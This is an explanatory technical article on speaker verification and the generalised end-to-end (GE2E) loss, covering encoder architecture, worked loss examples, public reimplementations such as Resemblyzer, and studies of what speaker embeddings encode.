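# Speaker verification with the generalised end-to-end (GE2E) loss, and its use in voice authentication

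## What speaker verification is and where the GE2E loss came from

Speaker verification is deciding from a recording whether the speaker is the person they claim to be. Smart speakers use it to tell the members of a household apart, and some banks use it to check telephone customers. Most current systems rely on a speaker encoder, a neural network that turns a stretch of speech into a fixed-length list of numbers. The system compares that list with one it stored earlier for the claimed user, and accepts the speaker if the two are close enough.

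The generalised end-to-end (GE2E) loss is used to train the encoder. A loss is the quantity that training reduces, so the choice of loss determines what the network learns to do. Wan, Wang and two colleagues at Google introduced GE2E in *Generalized End-to-End Loss for Speaker Verification* (2017). The paper gives Voice Match, the feature that lets Google's devices recognise their users, as an application.

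### One claimed speaker, and sometimes one phrase

A speaker verification system starts from a claim, such as "this is Anna", compares the recording with Anna's stored voice only, and answers yes or no. This differs from identification, where the system has to find which person on a list of known people is speaking. The US standards institute NIST, which has run public evaluations of speaker recognition since 1996, calls each verification question a trial. A trial consists of one test recording and the enrolment recordings of one target person (NIST, 2024).

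Speaker verification is text-dependent if the user must say fixed words, and text-independent if the user may say anything. Text-dependent verification is easier because two recordings of the same phrase differ mainly in who spoke and under what conditions. When users can say anything, recordings also differ in sounds and length for reasons unrelated to identity. Google's early work used the strictest case, in which all users say the same phrase. The phrase was "Ok Google", which takes well under a second to say.

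The two kinds also disagree about what counts as a correct answer. Zeinali, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Text-dependent Speaker Verification (TdSV) Challenge 2024*, sort trials into four types:

| Who speaks | What they say | Text-dependent system should | Text-independent system should |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimed person | The right phrase | Accept | Accept |
| The claimed person | Another phrase | Reject | Accept |
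| Someone else | The right phrase | Reject | Reject |
| Someone else | Another phrase | Reject | Reject |

Only the second row differs. This matters for security because a text-independent check can accept a recording of the right person saying something unrelated to the login.

### From recording to decision

Heigold, Moreno and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Text-Dependent Speaker Verification*, divide the standard procedure into three stages.

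Developers train the encoder once, before anyone uses the system, on a large collection of speech from known speakers, often thousands of them. The eventual users are normally not among these speakers, so training succeeds only if the encoder learns what distinguishes voices in general.

Each user enrols once by recording a few utterances, usually fewer than ten in Google's case. The encoder turns each utterance into an embedding, a fixed-length vector that represents it (called a d-vector in Google's papers). The system averages these embeddings and stores the result as the user's voiceprint.

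The last stage, the test, happens at every verification attempt. The encoder turns the new recording into an embedding, and the system scores it against the claimed user's voiceprint and accepts the speaker if the score exceeds a threshold fixed in advance.

The usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For an embedding $e$ and a voiceprint $c$ it is

$$\cos(e, c) = \frac{e \cdot c}{\|e\|\,\|c\|}$$

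where the top is the sum of the products of matching entries and the bottom is the product of the two lengths. Real embeddings have tens or hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose Anna's voiceprint is (4, 3) and a new recording gives (3, 4). Both vectors have length 5, the sum of products is 12 + 12 = 24, and the score is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. A second recording gives (0, 5). Its score is 15/25 = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. With a threshold of 0.8 the system accepts the first and refuses the second. Doubling the first embedding to (6, 8) changes nothing, because only direction counts. The score can run from −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions, to 1, for vectors that point the same way.

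A system that uses a threshold can make two kinds of mistake. The false accept rate is the share of other people's attempts that it accepts, and the false reject rate is the share of the true user's attempts that it refuses. (NIST calls these errors "false alarm" and "missed detection".) Raising the threshold lowers the false accept rate and raises the false reject rate. Suppose a system receives 1,000 attempts by impostors and 1,000 by true users. At a threshold of 0.6, it might accept 50 impostors and refuse 10 true users. At 0.8, it might accept 5 and refuse 80. Somewhere in between, say at 0.7, it makes 30 mistakes of each kind. Both rates are then 3%, which is the system's equal error rate (EER).

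Researchers like the EER because it summarises a system's accuracy in one number without anyone having to choose a threshold. Deployed systems rarely run at the EER threshold, since false acceptances and false rejections have different consequences for a bank than for a smart speaker.

The EER also depends on the test. VoxCeleb1-O, now a standard test, consists of pairs of clips from YouTube videos of celebrities. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *ReDimNet2+*, reached an EER of 0.35% on it with four-second excerpts, still using cosine similarity as the score. The model they started from has a published EER of 0.29% on full-length clips, but its public version scored 1.60% when they ran it on four-second excerpts. They do not establish how much of that gap comes from the shorter audio. When they put the test recordings through 26 kinds of degradation, such as telephone codecs,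 filters and noise, and pooled the scores, their best system's EER rose from 0.35% to 1.99%. They warn that an EER below 1% on VoxCeleb1 does not prove that a system will be reliable in real use, and the warning applies to every low EER cited below.

### From i-vectors to d-vectors

The idea of turning an utterance into one short vector is older than the neural encoders. It became standard with the i-vector, which Dehak, Kenny and colleagues (2011), in *Front-End Factor Analysis for Speaker Verification*, built from classical statistics. They began with a general model of speech, a mixture of 2,048 bell-shaped clusters, each covering some region of the sounds that people make. A given utterance shifts the centres of these clusters a little. Written one after another, the shifted centres form a vector $M$ with more than 100,000 entries, far too many to estimate well from one phone call. Dehak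 and colleagues therefore assumed that the shifts follow a much smaller number of directions:

$$M = m + Tw$$

Here $m$ holds the centres of the general model, $T$ is a matrix learned from many recordings, and $w$ is the i-vector, which has 400 entries in their experiments.

The i-vector captures whatever made the utterance differ from average speech, including the telephone line as well as the speaker. Dehak and colleagues chose this deliberately. Earlier methods had used separate sets of directions for the speaker and the channel, but an experiment had shown that the channel part also contained information about the speaker. They therefore kept everything in one vector and removed the channel effects afterwards, with transformations that shrink the differences between recordings of one person. To decide whether two recordings came from the same speaker, they compared the cosine between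 the two vectors with a threshold. They ignored the vectors' length because they believed it reflects the channel and the session more than the speaker. This gave an EER of 1.12% on the male English telephone trials of NIST's 2008 evaluation.

Later systems often replaced the cosine with PLDA (probabilistic linear discriminant analysis), a statistical model that separates variation between speakers from variation between recordings of the same speaker. I-vectors with PLDA were the dominant method when Google's researchers first tried a neural network instead.

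That attempt came in 2014, when Variani, Lei and colleagues, in *Deep Neural Networks for Small Footprint Text-Dependent Speaker Verification*, trained a network on a related task: identifying which of 496 training speakers had produced a fraction of a second of speech. The network could not handle new users directly, because it could only name those 496 speakers. But to tell them apart, it had to compute features of their voices, and the researchers hoped that these features would describe other voices too. They removed the final layer, which names speakers, and used the activity of the layer before it. The average of this activity over all the frames (short slices of audio) in an utterance was the first d-vector.

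On its own, the d-vector system was less accurate than the older i-vector method. In a test with 150 new speakers saying "ok google", and four enrolment utterances each, it had an EER of 4.54%, against 2.83% for an i-vector system of similar size. Part of the difference came from score normalisation, which rescales each score by reference to other speakers. This lowered the i-vector EER from 3.50% to 2.83% but did not help the d-vectors. In cafeteria noise, the two systems were almost equally accurate. Adding their scores together gave an EER lower than that of i-vectors alone, by a relative 14% in clean audio and 25% in noise. The network was therefore capturing information that the i-vectors missed, even though nobody had trained it for verification.

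### Training on the verification task itself

Heigold and colleagues, also at Google, objected that a loss for naming speakers does not match the way a verifier works. A verifier compares a new utterance with an average of a few enrolment utterances and applies a threshold, rather than choosing from a list of training speakers. There were also practical objections. The final layer needs its own set of weights for every training speaker, so the computation per training step grows with the number of speakers, and each speaker must supply enough recordings to fit those weights.

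Their remedy was to make every training step a small rehearsal of the real procedure. A step takes one utterance to be tested and up to N utterances from a single speaker, who plays the part of the enrolled user. The same network turns them all into embeddings. The enrolment embeddings are averaged into a speaker model, and the cosine similarity $S$ between the test embedding and this model goes through a logistic function:

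$$p(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(wS + b)}}$$

The loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the system assigns to the correct decision, which is "accept" if the test utterance comes from the enrolled speaker and "reject" if it does not. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ along with the network. The decision threshold is $S = -b/w$, where $p(\text{accept})$ equals one half, so training sets the threshold too. The method is called "end-to-end" because a single loss is used to train the whole system, from audio to decision.

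They also had the network process the whole phrase at once, whereas Variani and colleagues had averaged over separate frames. They used two training sets, one of 2 million utterances from 4,000 speakers and one of 22 million from 80,000, and tested on "Ok Google" recordings from about 3,000 speakers. The last system in the table uses an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes the audio frame by frame and retains information from earlier frames. The other networks are feedforward and have no such memory.

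| System | Training utterances | EER | EER with score normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-vector with PLDA | Part of the 2 million | 4.66% | 4.89% |
| Frame-level network, trained to name speakers | 2 million | 3.86% | 3.32% |
| Whole-phrase network, trained to name speakers | 2 million | 2.90% | 2.28% |
| Whole-phrase network, trained to name speakers | 22 million | 2.69% | 2.08% |
| Whole-phrase network, end-to-end | 2 million | 2.86% | 2.85% |
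| Whole-phrase network, end-to-end | 22 million | 2.04% | 2.14% |
| LSTM, end-to-end | 22 million | 1.36% | not reported |

The error rate fell from about 4.7% for i-vectors to 2.04% for a small feedforward network and 1.36% for an LSTM. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the new loss. The i-vector system was trained on far less data, and Heigold and colleagues called it reasonable but not fully state of the art. They attributed most of the gain to treating the phrase as a whole. The loss contributed less. A network trained to name speakers reached 2.08% with the large training set and score normalisation, and it was ahead on the small set. With the large set, the end-to-end loss gave about the same accuracy without score normalisation, and the computation needed for training did not grow with the number of speakers. The LSTM was more accurate still, but it needed about ten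 times as many multiplications and additions as the small network.

A smaller result from Heigold and colleagues supports the idea of rehearsal more directly. They varied the number of utterances used in the speaker model during training. The EER was lowest at around five, close to the average of six that real users enrolled with, and rose to 2.25% when training used only one.

Wan and colleagues, again including Moreno, later named this method the tuple-based end-to-end loss, or TE2E. Each tuple is one training example, made up of M enrolment utterances from one speaker and a test utterance. Training alternates between positive tuples, in which the test utterance comes from the same speaker, and negative ones, in which it comes from somebody else. With five enrolment utterances, the network has to process six recordings to obtain one score for one pair of speakers, which makes learning slow.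 In a negative tuple the two speakers may sound nothing alike, in which case the network already gets the answer right and learns little. A handful of recordings from each of several speakers allows many more comparisons, including the hard ones between similar voices. GE2E uses them all by scoring every recording in a large batch against the average embedding of every speaker in it.

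## How the encoder turns speech into an embedding

Speech systems commonly use 16,000 samples per second, so a four-second recording is a list of 64,000 numbers. The text-independent encoder that Wan and colleagues trained with GE2E converts this list into 256 numbers, using ordinary signal processing and a neural network.

### From sound to log-mel energies

The software cuts the audio into frames 25 milliseconds long and starts a new frame every 10 milliseconds. A frame has to be short because the frequencies in speech change as the mouth moves. But it should also be long enough to span a couple of vibrations of the vocal cords, which last about 10 milliseconds each in a deep voice. Because the frames overlap, a brief sound at the edge of one frame falls nearer the middle of another.

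For each frame, the software computes the energy at every frequency and adds these energies up in 40 bands. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. They follow the mel scale, which approximates how people hear differences in pitch. A common formula for it is

$$m = 2595 \, \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right)$$

where $f$ is the frequency in hertz. Going from 200 to 300 Hz covers about 119 mels, while going from 5,000 to 5,100 Hz covers only about 20. The encoder therefore receives the most detail at low frequencies, where the pitch of the voice and the main resonances of the vowels lie.

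The last step is to take the logarithm of each band's energy. Loud and quiet sounds can differ in energy by a factor of many thousands, and the logarithm brings them into a similar range. It also turns a microphone's effect on each band into a constant shift, which a network can learn to discount. For example, a microphone that halves the energy in some band subtracts the same amount from that band's logarithm in every frame. Each frame is now a list of 40 log-mel energies, and four seconds of speech give about 400 frames.

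Pauses carry information about the room and the microphone but almost none about the speaker, so a voice activity detector removes them. Wan and colleagues do not describe theirs. Tayebi Arasteh (2020) rebuilt the system on public data and gives the steps in full in *An Empirical Study on Text-Independent Speaker Verification based on the GE2E Method*. That version evens out the volume, removes silent and very quiet stretches, and discards any stretch of speech shorter than 1.8 seconds. For enrolment and testing, it joins what is left. The 1.8-second rule suits the audiobooks used in that study, but it could discard nearly everything said by a caller who answers questions in single words.

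### The LSTM layers

The network is a stack of three LSTM layers. Each layer has 768 memory cells, and each cell holds one number that the layer updates at every frame. The standard equations for a layer of this kind are

$$z_t = f_t \odot z_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(W x_t + U r_{t-1} + b)$$

$$r_t = P\,(o_t \odot \tanh(z_t))$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at frame $t$, $z_t$ holds the 768 cell values, $r_t$ is the layer's output, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The lists $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$, called gates, have entries between 0 and 1. The layer computes them at each frame from $x_t$ and $r_{t-1}$, using weights learned in training. The gate $f_t$ sets how much of its old value a cell keeps, $i_t$ sets how much new material it adds, and $o_t$ sets how much of the cell appears in the output.

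Suppose a cell holds 0.5, its keep gate is 0.9, its add gate is 0.2 and the new material is 1. The cell then holds 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.65. A second is 100 frames, so if the keep gate stayed at 0.9, only about 0.00003 of that value (0.9 to the power of 100) would remain a second later. At 0.993, about half would remain. Training can push the keep gates of some cells close to 1, which lets those cells accumulate evidence about a voice over the whole segment.

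The projection matrix $P$ compresses the 768 cell outputs to 256 values. Only these 256 values go to the next layer and back into the same layer at the next frame, which greatly reduces the number of weights. The network has about 4.7 million weights, calculated from the layer sizes. Tayebi Arasteh's version also has 768 cells per layer but compresses only once, after the third layer, and has 12.1 million weights.

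Wan and colleagues keep only the top layer's output at the last frame, which can depend on every frame in the segment, and pass it through one more linear layer. The first d-vectors, from Variani and colleagues, were plain averages over frames, so a frame of background hiss counted as much as a clear vowel, whereas an LSTM can learn to give the vowel more weight.

Finally, the encoder divides the 256 values by their length:

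$$e = \frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|}$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's output. An output of (3, 4), for instance, has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Every embedding now has length one, so the cosine similarity of two embeddings is simply the sum of the products of their entries. The training loss, which pulls embeddings of one speaker together and pushes those of different speakers apart, works on these scaled vectors.

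### Recordings longer than a window

Wan and colleagues trained the encoder on segments of 140 to 180 frames. Its LSTM can process a recording of any length in one pass, but a network is most reliable on inputs like those it was trained on. At test time they therefore cut each recording into windows of 160 frames, about 1.6 seconds, each overlapping the previous one by half.

For the four-second recording of about 400 frames, the windows start at frames 0, 80, 160 and 240. The network processes each window separately, starting with an empty memory, and produces one output for each. The encoder scales each output to length one and averages the four, entry by entry, to get the recording's embedding. Frames 80 to 319 fall into two windows each, while the first and last 80 frames fall into only one, so the beginning and end of the recording count for somewhat less than the middle.

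Scaling each window's embedding to length 1 before averaging gives each window equal weight. The average is usually a little shorter than 1, and it gets shorter as the embeddings differ more in direction. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is (0.8, 0.4), which has a length of about 0.89.

In a later Google paper, *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018) describe the procedure differently. They used an encoder with the same layer sizes, also trained on 1.6-second segments, to control which voice a speech synthesiser produces. They cut recordings into 800-millisecond windows, which would give nine windows for the same four seconds, and they scale the averaged embedding to length one again. They do not explain the shorter windows. The extra scaling does not affect a cosine score between two recordings,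 because cosine ignores length. It matters slightly when a system averages several enrolment recordings, because without it a recording whose window embeddings differ more from one another has less influence on the voiceprint.

### The smaller encoder for keywords

For "OK Google" and "Hey Google", Wan and colleagues used a much smaller network. A keyword detector finds the phrase and passes on only the frames that contain it, usually 800 milliseconds, so the system needs no sliding windows. The encoder again has three LSTM layers, but each has 128 cells projected to 64 values, and the embedding has 64 entries. The network has roughly 0.2 million weights. This is sufficient because the words never vary much, and the network needs little enough computation to run every time someone addresses the device.

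Google still used this pairing in 2021. In *SpeakerStew*, Chojnacka, Pelecanos and colleagues (2021) describe a keyword encoder with 235,000 weights and a text-independent encoder with 1.3 million, which processes both the keyword and the request that follows. When they trained both on 12 languages, the EER for English speakers was 2.47% with the keyword encoder and 0.91% with the larger one. Besides having more capacity, the larger encoder received about 3.7 seconds of speech instead of 0.7. The system uses only the keyword encoder's score when that score is clearly high or clearly low, and runs the larger encoder only in doubtful cases. On the English data, it ran the larger encoder for 27% of attempts, and accuracy was no worse than if it had done so for every attempt.

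### Resemblyzer and other public versions

Google has not released the encoder from the 2017 paper or the recordings used to train it. On their project page, Wan and colleagues link to several third-party reimplementations but decline to endorse any of them. They also link to a pretrained model from 2024, TFLite Hub's *Conformer based multilingual speaker encoder*. Its developers trained it with the GE2E loss on public data only, but it cannot replace the original LSTM because it is a conformer, a newer design that combines convolution with attention.

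Many people who work with "the GE2E encoder" use *Resemblyzer*, a free Python package. It began as a side project of Real-Time Voice Cloning, an open-source program for imitating voices, and a model trained with either works in the other. Resemblyzer's encoder has three LSTM layers of 256 cells, with no projection inside the layers, and outputs 256 values. It uses the same frames, 40 mel bands and 1.6-second windows as Google's encoder, but its input is the band energies rather than their logarithms.

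The encoder released with the Real-Time Voice Cloning program was trained on 3,201 hours of speech from 8,371 speakers, taken from LibriSpeech audiobooks and VoxCeleb videos, according to *Repository*, an online catalogue entry for the program's models. Google's training data had 36 million utterances from 18,000 speakers. Jia and colleagues put the median utterance length at 3.9 seconds, which suggests a total of about 39,000 hours.

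| Encoder | Cells per layer | Embedding size | Weights | Training speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google 2017, any words | 768, projected to 256 | 256 | about 4.7 million | 18,000 |
| Google 2017, keyword | 128, projected to 64 | 64 | about 0.2 million | over 600,000 |
| Google 2021, any words | 384, projected to 128 | 128 | 1.3 million | up to 196,000 |
| Resemblyzer design | 256 | 256 | about 1.4 million | 8,371 |
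| Tayebi Arasteh | 768 | 256 | 12.1 million | 921 |

(The figures marked "about" follow from the layer sizes.)

Resemblyzer's encoder also replaces every negative value in the embedding with zero before scaling it. The cosine similarity between two embeddings without negative values can't be negative, so scores range from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1. Unrelated voices can therefore score well above zero, and a threshold chosen for another GE2E encoder isn't valid for Resemblyzer.

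According to its package description, Resemblyzer is recommended for speaker verification, with 5 to 30 seconds of speech for a voice profile, and works best on English. Resemble AI also uses it commercially in *Resemble Identity*, a voice verification service advertised as "Powered by Resemblyzer", which enrols a speaker from as little as four seconds of speech. Results for Resemblyzer therefore matter in their own right, but they are weak evidence about Google's Voice Match, which uses different networks and far more data.

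### What else an embedding contains

An ideal embedding would depend only on the speaker. Researchers check how close real embeddings come to this by probing, which means training a small classifier to predict some other property, such as which microphone was used, from the embedding alone. If the classifier does better than guessing, the embedding contains information about that property.

In *Probing Deep Speaker Embeddings for Speaker-related Tasks*, Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2022) compared a public reimplementation of the GE2E encoder, with three LSTM layers, to three newer or larger designs: x-vector, ResNetSE-34 and ECAPA-TDNN. The guessing rates below assume that all answers are equally common.

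| What the classifier had to name | Possible answers | Guessing | Accuracy across the four encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spoken keyword | 20 | 5% | high for all, up to 93.5% |
| The recording session | 232 | 0.4% | high for all, up to 86.2% |
| The emotion | 5 | 20% | 50% to 56% |
| The type of scene, such as drama or vlog | 11 | 9% | below 40% |

The keyword result is the most surprising, since the encoders are supposed to ignore the words. The emotion scores look modest, but Zhao and colleagues point out that even purpose-built emotion recognisers hardly exceed 80% on those recordings. They conclude that the embeddings hold little information about the scene, which seems to understate the result, since guessing would give 9%. The session result may be inflated, because different recordings usually feature different people and a classifier could identify the session by recognising who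 is in it.

Their GE2E encoder also verified speakers poorly, with an EER of 14.75% on VoxCeleb against 0.89% for ECAPA-TDNN. The test was hard and the network was small, but an error rate that high makes it risky to assume that Google's encoder retains the same information to the same degree.

Jia and colleagues provide evidence about what Google's own network encodes. Their synthesiser received only the text to be spoken and an embedding of the reference speaker, so any trait that passed from the reference recording to the synthetic speech must have been in the embedding. The synthetic speech clearly reproduced the speaker's gender, pitch range and vocal resonances, and to some extent their speaking rate. In informal listening, it sometimes also reproduced the rhythm and intonation of the particular reference clip. These depend more on the performance than on the person, so the same user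 may get a different embedding when reading aloud than when chatting.

Studies of other encoders suggest that such leakage is normal. In *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?* (2025, first presented in 2017), Wang, Qian and Yu tested i-vectors, frame-averaged d-vectors and the last-frame output of an LSTM, none of them trained with GE2E. From all three, a classifier could identify which of six handsets had made a recording far more often than chance. It could also distinguish normal speech from speech artificially slowed down or sped up by half, with 77% accuracy for the LSTM and 90% or more for the others. Only the LSTM embedding revealed the order of the words, which the classifier could identify almost perfectly. GE2E encoders also use the last frame, so their embeddings might reveal word order too. However, Wang and colleagues had trained their LSTM to recognise the sentence as well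 as the speaker, which must account for some of the result.

*Residual Information in Deep Speaker Embedding Architectures* (Stan, 2023) examined six more recent public encoders, using recordings of 46 people reading the same sentences. The GE2E LSTM was again not included. Recording conditions, text and duration were all still detectable in the embeddings. With every encoder, two recordings of the same person were less similar on average when made at home than in a studio. For the most accurate encoder, the average similarity was 0.67 at home and 0.75 in the studio. Different people recorded in each setting, so the room may not explain the whole difference.

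Language has an effect as well, and here there is direct evidence from GE2E training. Chojnacka and colleagues trained keyword encoders on one language at a time and tested them on others. On Japanese speakers, the English encoder had an EER of 3.14% and the Japanese one 1.12%, although the English training set had more than twice as many speakers. Pooling languages mostly removed the problem. Their text-independent encoder trained on 12 languages, none of them Chinese, reached 0.42% on Mandarin, better than the 0.60% of an encoder trained on Mandarin alone. (The text-independent encoders used a variant of the GE2E loss.)

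Bilingual users are harder to verify because they may enrol in one language and log in using another. *Disentangling Speaker and Language Effects in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification for Iberian Languages* (2026) reports that a bilingual speaker's average embedding shifts when the speaker changes language. The shift was largest for Portuguese, where its direction was also most consistent across speakers. However, the size of the shift did not reliably predict how much verification accuracy fell. Catalan and Basque produced similar shifts but different losses of accuracy.

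## How the GE2E loss trains the encoder

A new encoder has random weights, so its embeddings reflect the speaker only by chance. Training improves the weights in small steps. At each step, the software runs some recordings through the encoder, computes the loss, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. GE2E defines which recordings to use in each step and how to compute the loss from their embeddings. The recordings must be labelled by speaker, but they don't need transcripts.

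### One training step

Each training step uses a batch of N speakers with M utterances each. Wan and colleagues chose 64 speakers and 10 utterances, or 640 recordings in total. For text-independent training, they cut a random segment from each recording, keeping all segments in a batch the same length.

The encoder turns the recordings into 640 embeddings. Write $e_{ji}$ for the embedding of speaker $j$'s utterance $i$. The software averages each speaker's embeddings into a centroid, which stands in for the voiceprint of an enrolled user:

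$$c_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e_{km}$$

It then scores every embedding against every centroid:

$$S_{ji,k} = w \cos(e_{ji}, c_k) + b$$

These 40,960 scores form the similarity matrix, which has 640 rows and 64 columns. Each row holds one score for the right speaker and 63 for wrong ones, and training should make the right one high and the others low. Training also adjusts $w$ and $b$, which start at 10 and −5, along with the encoder's weights. Wan and colleagues adjusted $w$ and $b$ at a hundredth of the normal rate to keep training smooth, and they kept $w$ positive so that a higher cosine always means a higher score.

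The centroids come from the same encoder in the same step as the embeddings, so updating the encoder's weights moves both. The software then discards the embeddings and centroids and draws a new batch. It therefore stores nothing for individual training speakers and does not need a speaker-naming network's final layer, which can be very large. In *Clustering-based hard negative sampling for supervised contrastive speaker verification*, Masztalski, Romaniuk and colleagues (2025) trained a small encoder of about 2 million weights on more than 120,000 speakers. A naming layer would have added over 23 million weights.

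### Leaving an utterance out of its own centroid

The formula above has a flaw when used to compare an utterance with its own speaker's centroid. The centroid is an average that includes the utterance, so the two would be somewhat similar even if the encoder had learned nothing.

Suppose an untrained encoder gives every recording an embedding at right angles to all the others. The cosine between any two different recordings is then zero, even if they come from the same person. But each embedding makes up a tenth of its own speaker's centroid, and this alone gives it a cosine of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32, with that centroid. With 64 speakers and the starting values of $w$ and $b$, this would cut the softmax loss (defined below) from 4.16, the value for guessing, to about 1.3. With only two utterances per speaker, the cosine would be 0.71.

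Wan and colleagues therefore leave the utterance out when they compare it with its own speaker:

$$c_j^{(-i)} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m \neq i} e_{jm}$$

In a batch with ten utterances per speaker, each utterance is compared with a centroid averaged from its speaker's other nine embeddings, while the other speakers' centroids average all ten. "Generalized End-to-End Loss for Speaker Verification" reports that leaving the utterance out made training stable and helped to avoid "trivial solutions", but does not describe those solutions. It also makes training more realistic, since a login attempt is never part of the voiceprint it has to match.

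Later work with the loss has handled this problem in different ways. *Synthetic Speech Source Tracing using Metric Learning* (2025), where the "speakers" are speech synthesisers, keeps the leave-one-out rule. *GE2E-KWS* (2024), which applies the loss to spoken keywords, uses half of each keyword's recordings for the centroid and the other half as tests. This split makes the comparison cleaner but leaves fewer recordings for each centroid.

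### The softmax and contrast forms

Wan and colleagues offer two ways to turn a row of the matrix into a loss. The softmax form is

$$L(e_{ji}) = -S_{ji,j} + \log \sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(S_{ji,k})$$

Dividing the exponential of each score in the row by the sum of the row's exponentials gives each speaker in the batch a share between 0 and 1. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct speaker's share. It is close to zero when that share is close to 1, and it grows as the other speakers' combined share increases.

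The contrast form looks at only two scores in the row, the right speaker's and that of the most similar wrong speaker:

$$L(e_{ji}) = 1 - \sigma(S_{ji,j}) + \max_{k \neq j} \sigma(S_{ji,k})$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function again. The total loss for the batch is the sum over all 640 utterances, in whichever form the developers have chosen.

Three speakers are enough to compare the two. The table below has an easy utterance, which lies close to its own speaker's centroid and far from the others, and a hard one, which lies almost as close to a second speaker's centroid as to its own. Each cell shows the cosine and then the score, $10 \times \text{cosine} - 5$.

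| Utterance | Own centroid | Nearest rival | Other rival | Softmax loss | Contrast loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 → 3 | 0.3 → −2 | 0.1 → −4 | 0.008 | 0.17 |
| Hard | 0.6 → 1 | 0.5 → 0 | 0.1 → −4 | 0.32 | 0.77 |

For the easy utterance, the softmax loss is $-3 + \log(e^{3} + e^{-2} + e^{-4})$, or about 0.008. The contrast loss is $1 - 0.953 + 0.119$, or about 0.17.

The hard utterance has about 40 times the softmax loss of the easy one, and between four and five times the contrast loss. The update, however, depends on how steeply the loss changes when a score changes. In the softmax form, the size of the gradient for the right speaker's score is one minus that speaker's share, which is 0.008 for the easy utterance and 0.27 for the hard one, about 36 times as much. In a batch of 600 utterances like the easy one and 40 like the hard one, the 40 would supply about 70% of the sum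 of these gradient sizes. In the contrast form, the sizes are 0.045 and 0.20, and the same 40 utterances would supply only 22%.

A full batch weakens the effect. If the hard and easy utterances each had 62 distant rivals at cosine 0.1 instead of one, the softmax losses would be 0.58 and 0.06, a ratio of about nine, because the small terms from the distant rivals add up. The contrast losses would not change. The ratio also depends heavily on $w$. At $w = 20$, the same similarities give softmax losses of 0.13 and 0.0001. Training adjusts $w$ and therefore changes how strongly the hard cases dominate, but Wan and colleagues do not report its final value.

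Without scaling, the softmax form would barely distinguish the two utterances. On the raw cosines of the three-speaker example, their losses are 0.74 and 0.92. Jung, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Clustering-Free End-to-End Spoof Diarization with Encoder-Decoder Attractors*, point out that the loss on raw cosines also has a minimum above zero, because cosines lie between −1 and 1. The minimum is 0.67 for eight classes, and their formula gives about 2.25 for 64. They adopted GE2E's scaling, with the same starting values, in a system that finds the synthetic parts of a recording and groups them by the method that produced them. The scaling lowered their main error measure from 18.7% to 16.0%, averaged over three training runs.

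The offset $b$ affects only the contrast form of the loss. In the softmax form, it adds the same amount to every score in the row and cancels out, so its value after training can't be used to set a decision threshold.

The two forms also differ in how they treat utterances that the encoder places far from the right speaker. Suppose an utterance has a cosine of 0.1 to its own speaker's centroid and 0.8 to another speaker's. In the softmax form, the pull towards the right speaker is close to its maximum of 1. In the contrast form it is 0.018, less than for the easy utterance in the table, because the logistic function is nearly flat at such low scores. The weak pull could help if the recording has the wrong speaker label, but it also makes the encoder learn slowly from its worst mistakes on correctly labelled recordings.

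Wan and colleagues found the contrast form better for keywords and the softmax form slightly better for speech without set wording, but they give no figures. Chojnacka and colleagues still used the contrast form for the keyword encoder in their 2021 system. Jung and colleagues got an error of 21.0% with a contrast loss and 16.0% with the scaled softmax, but their task was different, with a handful of classes per recording, so the result doesn't show which form is better for verifying speakers.

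### What the loss can miss

A loss can emphasise hard cases only if they are in the batch. With 64 speakers drawn at random from 18,000, the chance that a given speaker's closest soundalike is also in the batch is about one in 290, so the "nearest rival" is usually just the most similar of the 63 other speakers drawn.

Masztalski and colleagues tested the effect of putting similar voices in the same batch more often. They averaged ten embeddings per training speaker, sorted the speakers into 50 groups of similar voices, and built each batch of 650 speakers from five or six whole groups. The EER on a public test of pairs with the same gender and nationality fell from 3.17% to 2.70%. With random batches and a loss that gave similar voices more weight, it fell only to 3.02%. They used SupCon, a different contrastive loss, but the reasoning also applies to GE2E and is most relevant to households,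 where relatives often sound alike.

The softmax form also compares scores only within a row, one utterance at a time, while a deployed verifier applies one threshold to everybody. Suppose one recording has a cosine of 0.5 with its own speaker and 0.1 with its nearest rival, and another has 0.9 and 0.6. With one rival each, the softmax losses are 0.02 and 0.05, both small because each recording scores well above its rival with its own speaker. But any threshold low enough to accept the first recording's true speaker, at 0.5, also accepts the second recording's impostor, at 0.6.

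Google researchers addressed this in *Dr-Vectors* (Pelecanos, Wang and Lopez Moreno, 2021), which arranges the scores in blocks of 16 test recordings by 16 speakers. Its "extended-set" loss compares each correct score with all 240 wrong scores in its block, instead of only the 15 in its own row. The EERs in the table are averaged over English, Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin, and all use cosine scoring.

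| Training loss | Clean audio | Noisy audio |
|---|---|---|
| GE2E, softmax form | 0.96% | 2.50% |
| Accept-or-reject loss on each score | 0.95% | 2.29% |
| GE2E, extended-set softmax | 0.77% | 1.71% |

The extended set cut errors by a fifth in clean audio and by almost a third in noise. The loss in the middle row treats every score as a separate yes-or-no question, much as Heigold and colleagues had done in 2015, and it did at least as well as the standard softmax form. Pelecanos and colleagues caution that they did not try other settings, such as larger batches, so the small differences between those two losses may not hold elsewhere. Still, the result is some reason to credit GE2E's gains more to the many comparisons in each batch than to the softmax.

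### How many TE2E steps one update replaces

Wan and colleagues argue that, for each utterance in the batch, one GE2E update is equivalent to at least $2(N-1)$ steps of TE2E, their earlier method, which learns from one tuple at a time.

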